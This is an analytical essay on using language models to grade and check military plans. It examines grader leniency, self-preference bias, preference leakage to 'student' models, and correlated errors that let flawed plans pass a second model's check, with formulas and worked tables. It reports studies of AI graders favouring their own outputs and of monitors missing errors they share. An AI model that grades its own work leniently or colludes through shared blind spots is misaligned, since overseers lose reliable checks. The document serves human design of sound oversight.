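The clearest measurement of leniency comes from teaching. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts also checked the feedback from six of the models. Most of the models accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback.

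Because only about 7.5 percent of the labelled feedback was invalid, a grader with those two rates would still be right 91 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on invalid feedback, rejecting 53.5 percent, but it also rejected 16 percent of the valid feedback, more than any other model. Over a quarter of the invalid feedback was accepted by all 14 graders.

Jain and colleagues call the pattern "agreeableness bias". The name describes the errors but doesn't explain them, because the experiment doesn't show whether a grader avoids contradiction or overlooks faults. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and a comment on a student's program is much smaller than a plan. Model graders are not always lenient. GPT-4 rejected nearly all the correct answers in the graph-colouring experiment, and GPT-5.5 was stricter than the air traffic control expert. But in the WARBENCH comparison with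 lawyers, 2026 models still missed more violations than they wrongly reported.

Jain and colleagues' prompt described the feedback as coming from a teaching assistant, although it also warned that the feedback might be invalid. The title might have made the graders more deferential, but the experiment had no version without it for comparison. Military plans carry names, ranks and approval blocks, so a grader could conceivably give the same flawed plan a higher score if a general had signed it than if a captain had.

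The closest evidence on whether stated authorship biases graders comes from medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared graders that could see which model had written an answer with graders that could not, and the difference in bias was small. This result may not apply to military plans, because a general's name carries more authority than a model's. Removing names and ranks before grading takes almost no effort, and a staff that wants to know whether they matter can submit the same few flawed plans under different ones.

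### What a lenient gate lets through

Suppose 30 of 100 plans are flawed, and a gate passes 95 percent of the sound plans and catches 60 percent of the flawed ones. On average, it passes 66.5 sound plans and 12 flawed ones, so about 15 percent of the plans that pass are flawed. If it catches only 25 percent of the flawed plans, which was the upper limit for Jain and colleagues' graders in most cases, it passes 22.5 of them, and the flawed share of passed plans rises to about 25 percent.

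The table also applies two results from the Python experiment to the same 100 plans, only as an illustration. In the "four-vote veto", Jain and colleagues rejected an item if at least four of the 14 graders called it invalid.

| Gate | Sound plans passed (of 70) | Flawed plans passed (of 30) | Flawed share of passed plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Passes 95% of sound plans, catches 60% of flawed ones | 66.5 | 12 | 15% |
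| Passes 95% of sound plans, catches 25% of flawed ones | 66.5 | 22.5 | 25% |
| Four-vote veto | 66.9 | 20.7 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 58.7 | 14.0 | 19% |

The veto is barely better than a single lenient grader, even though it uses 14 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro does better but rejects about 11 sound plans, while the others reject three or four. The commander loses those options unless someone rereads the rejected plans.

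A staff that knows the gate's error rates can at least work out how many of the plans were sound to begin with. Let *s* be the true share of sound plans, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The gate passes most of the sound plans and some of the flawed ones, so the observed pass rate is

$$p = s(1 - f) + (1 - s)m$$

Solving for *s* gives

$$s = \frac{p - m}{1 - f - m}$$

The second gate passed 89 of the 100 plans, with a miss rate of 0.75 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. The formula gives (0.89 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.75), or 0.70, which is correct.

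When the gate is lenient, the denominator is small, so a small error in the measured miss rate changes the corrected figure a lot. If the staff had measured the miss rate as 0.80, the formula would have given 0.60, and at 0.70 it would have given 0.76. With the stricter gate, the same five-point errors change the result only to between 0.67 and 0.73. When *f* and *m* add up to 1, the gate passes sound and flawed plans at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information about whether a plan is sound.

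Even a perfect correction only estimates how many of the 89 passed plans are flawed, probably 22 or 23, and does not identify which ones. It is more useful for comparing two drafting models, or for deciding how many passed plans a person should read.

### Calibration, objections and quotas

To use the formula, a staff needs both error rates, which it can measure directly by running the gate on sound plans and on plans with known flaws. Jain and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method, estimating the share of valid feedback from each model by fitting the graders' error rates to the pass rates and any available human labels. Without labels, the estimate was off by up to 15.8 percentage points. With one model's feedback labelled, the method did about as well as the best voting rule, whose largest error was 2.8 points. With five models' feedback labelled, it was off by at most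 1.2 points.

Those labels covered flaws that the models had actually produced. Planted flaws take less work to collect, but if they are easier to spot than natural ones, the correction will overestimate the share of sound plans. Suppose the lenient gate catches half of the planted flaws but only a quarter of the natural ones. The staff would enter a miss rate of 0.50 and conclude that 87 percent of the plans were sound, when the true figure was 70 percent. This is reason enough to mix in real flaws from past exercises.

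Another idea is to make the grader write down the strongest objection to a plan before scoring it, so that it has to look for a flaw. Jain and colleagues' prompt asked for an analysis of each piece of feedback before the verdict, and the graders still let most of the invalid feedback through. But the prompt asked them to look for mistakes in the student's code, not to make the best case against the feedback, which might work better. Requiring an objection may also lead the grader to mark down more sound plans for bogus reasons. A sensible rule would let an objection lower the score only if it cites a passage and a person or a calculation confirms it.

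Forced ranking completely removes a uniform shift in scores, since the grader can't place every plan at the top. A gate could then fail the bottom 30 of every 100 plans, which works if about 30 are flawed. If only ten are flawed, the quota rejects at least 20 sound plans, and if 60 are flawed, at least 30 of them pass. Ranking also can't help a grader that can't distinguish the plan with the burning fuel from the plan without it. It is much better suited to choosing which plans a staff should read first than to deciding which are safe to use.

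### Why a model might favour its own plan

Self-preference can change which plan wins because, unlike general leniency, it raises only some of the scores. This can happen when a model grades a plan it drafted against one the staff wrote.

A grader could favour its own plans because it recognises the text. It could also respond to familiar phrasing and layout without identifying the author. Or the drafter and the grader may share a standard of what makes a plan good. A model that puts speed above protection will draft fast, lightly guarded convoys and then give high marks to fast, lightly guarded convoys, including those that a human staff has planned. Hiding the author's name can only help with recognition, and paraphrasing might help with familiar wording, but neither will change the standard. (A grader may also overlook a flaw because it would have made the same mistake, but that can happen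 without any favouritism.)

Early research on self-preference focused mostly on whether models recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defined self-preference as a model scoring its own text higher than other texts that human readers consider equally good. It reported that this preference strengthened linearly with a model's ability to recognise its own writing. To test whether recognition caused the preference, the experimenters fine-tuned models (trained them further on selected examples) until the models recognised their own writing almost perfectly.

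### Deserved and undeserved preference

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To test whether such preferences are justified, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths, factual and coding questions with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. On maths questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B, the most capable of the 11, was correct 97 percent of the times it chose its own answer.

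But when its own maths answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time. On factual questions, it did so 73 percent of the time. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did give one, they were generally more likely than weaker models to choose it.

Even the 86 percent figure may partly reflect poor grading rather than favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem is also badly placed to grade it and might have picked the wrong answer whoever had written it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* For each question that a grader had answered wrongly, they also measured how likely the grader was to vote for a wrong answer from another model. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B had a 62 percent chance of voting for its own wrong answer and about a 43 percent chance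 of voting for another model's, so only the 19-point difference counts as self-preference.

Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed an average of 89.6 percent of the measured bias, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. (The paper's abstract applies the 89.6 percent to a different quantity, but its body and conclusion support this reading.) In a rerun of the 2024 summarisation experiments, GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. The rerun used only 59 and 104 inferior summaries, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. Still, it removes much of the support for the idea that GPT-4 recognised and favoured its own summaries.

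The difference between the two explanations affects what a headquarters should buy. If a grader passes its own bad plans mainly because it can't judge that kind of plan, replacing it with an equally weak model from another company won't help much, but a better grader or a calculation that settles the point would. The remaining bias is not negligible, though, and it was often largest in the bigger models, which a staff would be most likely to choose.

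### A measure for plans

Plans have no known answers, so the comparison has to be with independent graders, either officers or models unrelated to the drafter. The measure is

$$\text{self-preference} = (G_{\text{own}} - I_{\text{own}}) - (G_{\text{other}} - I_{\text{other}})$$

where *G* is the grader's average score and *I* is the independent graders' average score for the same plans. The second bracket subtracts the grader's general leniency. Here is an invented example with scores out of 20:

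| Plans | Grader | Independent graders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's own | 15.0 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| Others' | 12.5 | 11.5 | 1.0 |

The grader scores other models' plans one point too high and its own plans two points too high, so its self-preference is 1.0 point. It rates its own plans 2.5 points above the others. Independent graders rate them 1.5 points above, and that part of the lead reflects better plans.

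The test needs plans by other writers. If one model has drafted all the plans and also grades them, the second bracket is empty, and self-preference can't be distinguished from leniency. Self-preference may then do little harm to the ranking, since every plan benefits, but it will still let more flawed plans through a gate. It also makes the correction formula unsafe, because a miss rate that a staff measured on human-written plans may be too low for plans the grader wrote.

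*The Judge Is Not Impartial* made a similar comparison using ranks and found that every model it tested ranked its own medical answer higher than outside graders did. This held after allowing for general leniency and the order of the answers.

For pass-or-fail criteria, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) divides the share of its own failures that a grader wrongly marks as passed by the same share for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the grader is. On coding tests, where running the code determines whether an answer passes, most of the 12 graders had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20.

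That ratio is less dramatic than it looks. GPT-5 can't have wrongly passed more than 100 percent of its own failures, so it wrongly passed at most 5 percent of the unrelated models' failures. Overall, 97 percent of its verdicts were correct. The ratio also combines results from different problems, and GPT-5's own failures are presumably on the ones it found hardest. Pombal and colleagues say that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but a staff using this ratio should also publish the two percentages it compares.

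Results also vary by task. When the models checked whether answers had followed simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above it. On medical conversations, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, while Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71, meaning that it was harder on its own failures than on other models'. The medical test had no answer key, so a majority vote of five models served as the reference. In that test, self-preference was stronger on subjective matters such as communication than on accuracy, and stronger on criteria that count against an answer. The last result is a concern for plan review, where many useful criteria count against a plan, such as "relies on an assumption nobody has confirmed".

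### Favouring a model's students

A grader's preference for its own writing can also benefit other models. Companies often train one model on text written by another, and the trained model picks up some of the writer's habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which received funding from the US Army Research Office, tested whether graders favour such "student" models. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of a small model on each set of answers. The three original models then graded the students' answers against each other.

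The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers in the pair. If a student wins 62 percent of contests when its own teacher grades and 38 percent when the other teacher does, its average is 50 percent and the score is about 24 percent. The study found a similar score, 23.6 percent, for GPT-4o and Gemini with students built on Mistral-7B. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was about zero. Every large score in the main experiment involved Gemini, so the effect depends heavily on which models are paired.

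It also depended on how close the grader was to the teacher. The scores below are for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between the grader and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer itself trained on the grader's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Recognition doesn't seem to explain this. When asked to identify their own students' answers, the teachers did little better than guessing. The answers still carried traces of their teachers, since a small text classifier could tell the three students apart with 82 percent accuracy. Rewriting the answers to remove style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, and removing formatting had nearly the same effect. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and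 programming, which fits a shared standard as well as familiar style.

A headquarters could create this problem by training a small model for a closed network on plans written by a large commercial model, then using the commercial model to choose between the small model's plans and those of a rival product. The small model would start with an advantage unrelated to the quality of its plans. Showing the small model a few example plans in the prompt instead of training it would probably be safer, because the leakage score for that method was slightly negative.

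### What reduces self-preference

Hiding the author is the obvious precaution, but in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* it removed only about 8 percent of the bias.

The evidence on paraphrasing conflicts. Removing style reduced leakage in the experiment above, but in a separate test in *Preference Leakage*, paraphrasing slightly increased GPT-4's bias toward its student model. The test used pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one and one answer came from the student. Bias was the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly chose the student's answer minus the rate at which it wrongly chose the other model's. It was 17.8 without any changes, 18.7 with paraphrasing and 18.3 with a changed prompt. Adjusting the scores using a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3. Paraphrasing is also risky for plans because it can change their meaning, for example by turning "on order" into "when ready".

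Chen and colleagues found that graders chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues, using their stricter control, found that the effect was inconsistent and that self-preference rose in some Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made no difference to self-preference on the instruction-following test. Reasoning may well make a grader more accurate, but a staff shouldn't count on it to remove favouritism.

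The evidence better supports using a grader from outside the drafter's family. Leakage fell as the grader became less closely related to the teacher, which suggests that distance helps. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found about as much bias towards a grader's family as towards the grader's own answer, but the family figure includes the grader's own answer, so it doesn't isolate bias towards other models in the family. The staff also can't always tell which models are related, since companies seldom disclose what they trained a model on.

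Excluding graders from the planner's own model family can make grading less accurate if the replacement is less capable. In Chen and colleagues' tests, models that solved more problems were also better at grading answers to them, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. A weaker model from another family might remove a point of favouritism but add several points of other grading error. The best replacement is an unrelated model that drafts plans about as well as the excluded one.

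In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a panel of graders from five model families showed less self-preference than its members and was at least as accurate, but some bias remained. A staff can go further by excluding models from the drafter's family from the vote on each plan. It should also be wary of using forced comparisons to correct leniency, because self-preference was much stronger when the graders compared two answers than when they checked each answer against yes-or-no criteria.

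### WARBENCH's panel grades itself

The three models on WARBENCH's grading panel also graded their own courses of action. Li and colleagues acknowledge that model graders can be biased, and they rely on the lawyers' checklists to control this. But Pombal and colleagues found that models favored their own outputs even when a program could check every criterion, so a checklist isn't enough to prevent this bias.

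WARBENCH doesn't include a test for self-preference in its main text or appendices. Its comparison with human experts comes closest, but it reports each grader's accuracy only across all cases together. The paper doesn't identify which model wrote each course of action, so a grader that was too harsh on other models' work and too lenient on its own could have the same accuracy as a fair one.

The published scores do allow an estimate of how much self-preference would matter. Each tactical score is the average of the three graders' scores. Weighting the published results by terrain gives these averages, on a scale from 0 to 1:

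| Model | On the panel? | Tactical score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Yes | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | No | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 0.65 |

GPT-5.4 Pro leads Gemini by about 0.02. Its own verdict counts for a third of its score, so it could produce that lead by overrating its own plans by about 0.06, or just over half a point on the graders' ten-point scale. DeepSeek would have to overrate its own plans by about 0.7 points to produce its lead over Qwen. Claude would have to do so by about two points to produce its lead over Gemini, which is harder to attribute to self-preference. No amount of self-preference by one grader in three could account for the gap between these models and the three small ones, which scored around 0.2.

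The panel decides legal compliance by majority vote, so a model's verdict on its own plan matters only when the other two graders disagree. Li and colleagues report 87 percent agreement between pairs of graders in their validation sample, so the model's own vote would decide about 13 percent of cases. GPT-5.4 Pro complied with the law in 88.5 percent of cases and Gemini in 85.0 percent. Self-preference could explain that gap, but it couldn't explain why the small models complied in fewer than 40 percent of cases.

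The overlap doesn't prove that the panel was biased. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark for child safety, also used three of the models it tested as graders, and found no strong pattern of graders going easier on their own families. Its comparison of the models changed little with the choice of graders, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only one. Gemini was also the least stable of the three graders and agreed least with human annotators.

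Li and colleagues could run a similar check without generating new plans. From the three graders' separate verdicts, they could score each panel member's plans using only the other two graders and see whether GPT-5.4 Pro still beats Gemini. The two remaining graders will sometimes disagree on legal questions, and a lawyer could decide those cases.

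## When the drafting and checking models make the same mistakes

A checking model that favours no author can still pass a bad plan if it makes the same mistakes as the drafting model. Suppose the drafting model sends loaded buses over a bridge on the hill road without asking how much weight the bridge can bear. A checking model that would also have skipped that question will find nothing wrong. Two models have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same items more often than their separate error rates would predict. The stronger this correlation, the fewer of the drafting model's mistakes the checking model will catch.

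### What correlation does to a second check

Suppose a plan depends on 100 separate judgements, such as which road to take or how long refuelling lasts. The drafting model gets a share *a* of them wrong, and the checking model, judging the same points, would get a share *b* wrong. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both get wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

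Suppose the drafting and checking models are each wrong on 20 percent of points. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same 4 percent. Correlation between their errors adds *r* times 16 percentage points, so at *r* = 0.5 both are wrong on 12 percent.

| Correlation | Drafter's errors missed (of 20) | Sound points wrongly faulted (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
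| 1 | 20 | 0 |

The checking model is wrong on 20 points in every row, so a staff that measures only its overall accuracy will see no difference between the rows. As its errors become more correlated with the drafting model's, more of them are misses and fewer are false alarms. Planners might even prefer the correlated checker because it raises few false alarms.

The table is slightly pessimistic because it counts every case where both models are wrong as a miss. If the hill road is right but the drafting model picks the river road and the checking model prefers a ferry, the checking model will still object. The dangerous case is when both models give the same wrong answer.

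Correlation also limits a panel. If every pair among *n* graders has the same correlation *r*, the uncertainty in their average vote is what it would be with this many independent graders:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Five graders with a correlation of *r* = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent graders. Adding more graders cannot raise this number above 1/*r*, which is 2 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) warns that the number describes lost information and doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

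### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. This depends on the teams making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers then ran every version on a million random test cases.

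Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case substantially more often than would be expected if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed together.

No copying is needed to explain this. The students named much the same parts of the problem as difficult, and a theory that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 shows why that is enough. Let *θ* be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. The chance that two independently written programs both fail, averaged over all inputs, is

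$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose no model makes errors on half the points in a plan, and every model has a 40 percent chance of error on each of the others. Each model is then wrong on 20 percent of points overall, but two models are both wrong on 8 percent, rather than the 4 percent expected if their errors were uncorrelated. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25 even if the models were developed separately.

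Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a 1989 refinement that dropped the assumption that the same inputs are hard for every team. If teams work in different ways, one team's hard cases may be another's easy ones, and joint failures can be rarer than if the teams failed independently. For example, a drafting model that errs only on fuel and a checking model that errs only on routes will never make the same mistake. This is the argument for choosing a checking model that differs from the drafting model as well as being good at checking.

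Diversity did reduce failures in practice, though by less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Bishop reports a NASA experiment in which an average trio of versions failed a quarter as often as a single version, and a flight-control experiment in which the improvement was about 13-fold. He also thinks the interceptor program may be something of a worst case, because its logic hides internal errors on most inputs and exposes them in many versions at once. Other critics objected to the use of students. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some supporters of the technique had described their work inaccurately.

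Bishop's review found that the shared faults often came from the specification, which is its most useful finding for military plans. In one experiment with reactor software, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found in all, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. In another, with teams in England, Norway and Finland, it caused every fault found when the researchers tested the finished programs against each other. Separate teams have little chance of correcting an error in a document they all trust. A drafting model and a checking model both rely on the order from higher headquarters and the intelligence annex, so they are likewise unlikely to correct errors in those documents.

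### Where shared mistakes come from

The drafting and checking models share some mistakes because of how companies built them, and the rest because of what the staff gives them to read. Buying a different model won't remove the mistakes that come from the staff's material.

| Source | Example in the evacuation plan | Would another developer's model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training text and doctrine | Both models have learned from the same manuals and expect the militia to defend a bridge as a regular army would | Partly, since companies train on much of the same public text |
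| Training on another model's output | The checking model learned from the drafting model's plans, which always allow ten minutes to load a bus | Yes, if the new model has no such link |
| The same documents | An outdated report lists the bridge as intact | No |
| The same prompt | Neither prompt mentions that hospital patients go first | No |
| The drafter's reasoning | The notes argue that the militia will stay put, and the checking model follows the argument | Probably not much; withholding the notes would |

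There is some evidence for the first two. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, summarises an audit that traced similar behaviour across model families to shared training text, training on other models' output and similar fine-tuning. The audit also found that graders approved too much when their behaviour was closely tied to that of the model they were grading. Graders also favour their "student" models, which is consistent with these findings.

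Research on correlated errors offers much less evidence on the last three, because it usually gives every model the same question and the same facts. Hossain and colleagues did vary the prompt, asking small open models either to pick the better of two answers or to score both first. On their main dataset, graders with the same prompt style were no more correlated than graders with different styles, so rewording a prompt probably does little to reduce correlation. Adding the missing sentence about hospital patients is different, because it gives the checking model a fact it didn't have.

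An outdated report is the hardest case. If both models rely on it, both will repeat its error, no matter how differently their developers trained them. A checking model given last week's aerial photographs could catch the mistake even if it were the same model as the drafter.

### Do stronger models err more alike?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, the models' wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time. Each question there has three wrong options, so picking among them at random would produce a match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options,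 the wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

Random picking is a weak baseline because one wrong option is usually more tempting than the others, to people as well as to models. Comparing different pairs of models is more informative. Sharing a developer raised the matching rate by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and about 13 points more often on Helm, where the increase was larger than the one from sharing a developer.

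The task in their third dataset is closer to grading a plan. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with their own on 450 pairs. The models' errors correlated at about 0.65. Human ratings are subjective, though, and a careless one makes every model look wrong in the same direction. Some of the correlation may therefore come from human error.

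Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The grading model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer right whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked some of their right answers wrong. A headquarters that checks a strong drafting model with a weaker one should expect the checker to reject some correct work as well as miss mistakes that both models make.

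Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models with CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy. CAPA is calculated like Cohen's kappa, but observed agreement is computed from the probability each model assigns to every option, and chance agreement is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions and always certain of their answers. By chance, both would be right on 64 percent of questions and would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3 percent, so chance agreement is about 65 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, CAPA is 0.15/0.35, or roughly 0.42.

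In their first experiment, the researchers had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar the models were. Nine models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Graders gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good graders. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as right, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice questions and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

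In the second experiment, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models were more alike. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity figures all come from multiple-choice questions, and that similarity is associated with high marks but may not cause them.

### Nine graders, about two votes

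Most of those models are old, and none could compete with today's best. Hossain and colleagues tested three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right on 91 to 93 percent of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the joint-error formula, two graders with that correlation that are each wrong on 8 percent of pairs will both be wrong on about 4.8 percent, compared with 0.6 percent if they were independent. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60 percent of the time. The three models together are equivalent to 1.4 independent graders. Five small open models had a lower correlation, 0.20, but were right on only 66 percent of pairs.

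This agrees with Kim and Goel that stronger models make more similar errors. The figure is uncertain (95 percent interval 0.42 to 0.68) because good graders make few errors to compare.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. On 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while nine independent graders would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. When all nine gave the same verdict, they were right 91 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected if they were independent. A commander who hears that nine models approved a plan should treat that as about two independent opinions.

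*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) has the most relevant result for guessing what an enemy will do. It compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical among human forecasters. The true gap may be smaller, because the human range comes from other research and any surprising event makes all cautious forecasters wrong together. Even so, a staff that asks three models whether the militia will attack should not take their agreement as confirmation.

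*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Most of the models deviated on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. Although drift in responses isn't the same as errors in a plan, the result suggests measuring the particular pair of models a staff intends to use rather than relying on an average.

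### Shared habits or hard questions?

Nikhil Garg, one of Kim's co-authors, has since helped to challenge the usual reading of these results. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty, as exam designers do. Most of the excess correlation shrank, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. This is Eckhardt and Lee's effect again, since even models with nothing in common will fail together on hard questions.

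Jo and colleagues then found a problem with their method. When they applied it to OpenAI's models alone, the correlation disappeared, although those models probably share much of their design and training. Without other models for comparison, the method attributes every shared mistake to the difficulty of the question. The correlation came back as they added other companies' models. If all current models share some blind spot, the method could be missing it on the full leaderboard too, and Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right.

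Two of the 2026 studies also tried to control for difficulty. Kohli measured it by disagreement among the human annotators, which explained only 7 to 14 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent graders would have achieved on his main dataset. Hossain and colleagues measured it by the errors of the small open models, and controlling for it hardly changed the correlation among the strongest models on their main dataset. Neither adjustment settles the dispute, because the items that are hard for people or small models may not be the ones that are hard for large models.

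When the drafting and checking models both miss a bridge's weight limit, the flawed plan gets through, and the reason they missed it affects what a headquarters should buy. If they missed it because of similar training, a model with different training may catch it. If such details are hard for models in general, a third company's product will probably miss it too, and the money would be better spent on an engineer or a database of bridges.

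### Choosing a different checker

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on pairing a drafter with a checker. In the study, 37 open models solved problems and checked their own and one another's solutions. "Verifier gain" is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If 60 percent of all answers are correct and 75 percent of accepted answers are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Models gained most from a checker in another model family and least from checking themselves. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled the drafter's.

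Training a model to reason made it better at checking answers from other model families, but not its own. Lu and colleagues suggest that such models already check themselves as they write. Qwen3 models did so in 96 percent of their answers, which would leave little for a second check to find. Checking helped most on mathematics and logic, and least where it required the same factual knowledge as answering. For the evacuation, a second model is therefore more useful for checking the timetable than for checking what weapons the militia has.

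Studies disagree about how much a model's family matters. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 between graders in the same family and 0.34 between graders from different ones. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found 0.67 and 0.53 on questions about images. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation among three Gemini models (0.40) as between leading models from different companies (0.42). In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), family also made no clear difference when small models made rough estimates of quantities. In most of that paper's tests, errors correlated at about 0.9 between two runs of the same model and about 0.6 between different models. A different model is therefore probably a better checker than a fresh session of the drafting model, but choosing one from another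 company doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes.

Mixed panels extend the same idea. Verga and colleagues proposed them in 2024 and found that a panel of smaller models from different developers did better than a single large grader on six datasets. Kohli replies that a panel should be compared with the best single grader. On his three datasets, the best of the nine models roughly matched the panel on one and beat it on the other two, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The SynthAVE panel beat each of its members, although its 21 graders were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among different models identified correct answers better than a model checking its own answers, on all seven of its test sets. That result supports using other models as checkers, but it doesn't show whether a whole panel is needed or one other model would be enough.

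A staff could also go too far in seeking models that make different mistakes, because weak graders' mistakes differ partly as a result of there being so many. The errors of Hossain and colleagues' small open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Adding five of the small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. This mixed panel was right on 91.5 percent of pairs, while the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok was right on 93.3 percent with an effective number of 1.4. The paper's introduction gives the mixed panel the highest accuracy, but its results for this dataset contradict that. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel led by 71 to 68 percent, a difference of about ten pairs.

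A panel can also use a rule other than majority vote. Knight and Leveson mention Swedish railway signals that turned red whenever two programs disagreed. Similarly, a gate could stop a plan if either of two checking models objects. If each model is wrong on 20 percent of plans and *r* is 0.5, for sound and flawed plans alike, the gate lets through 12 percent of flawed plans, compared with 20 percent for one model alone, but it stops 28 percent of sound ones.

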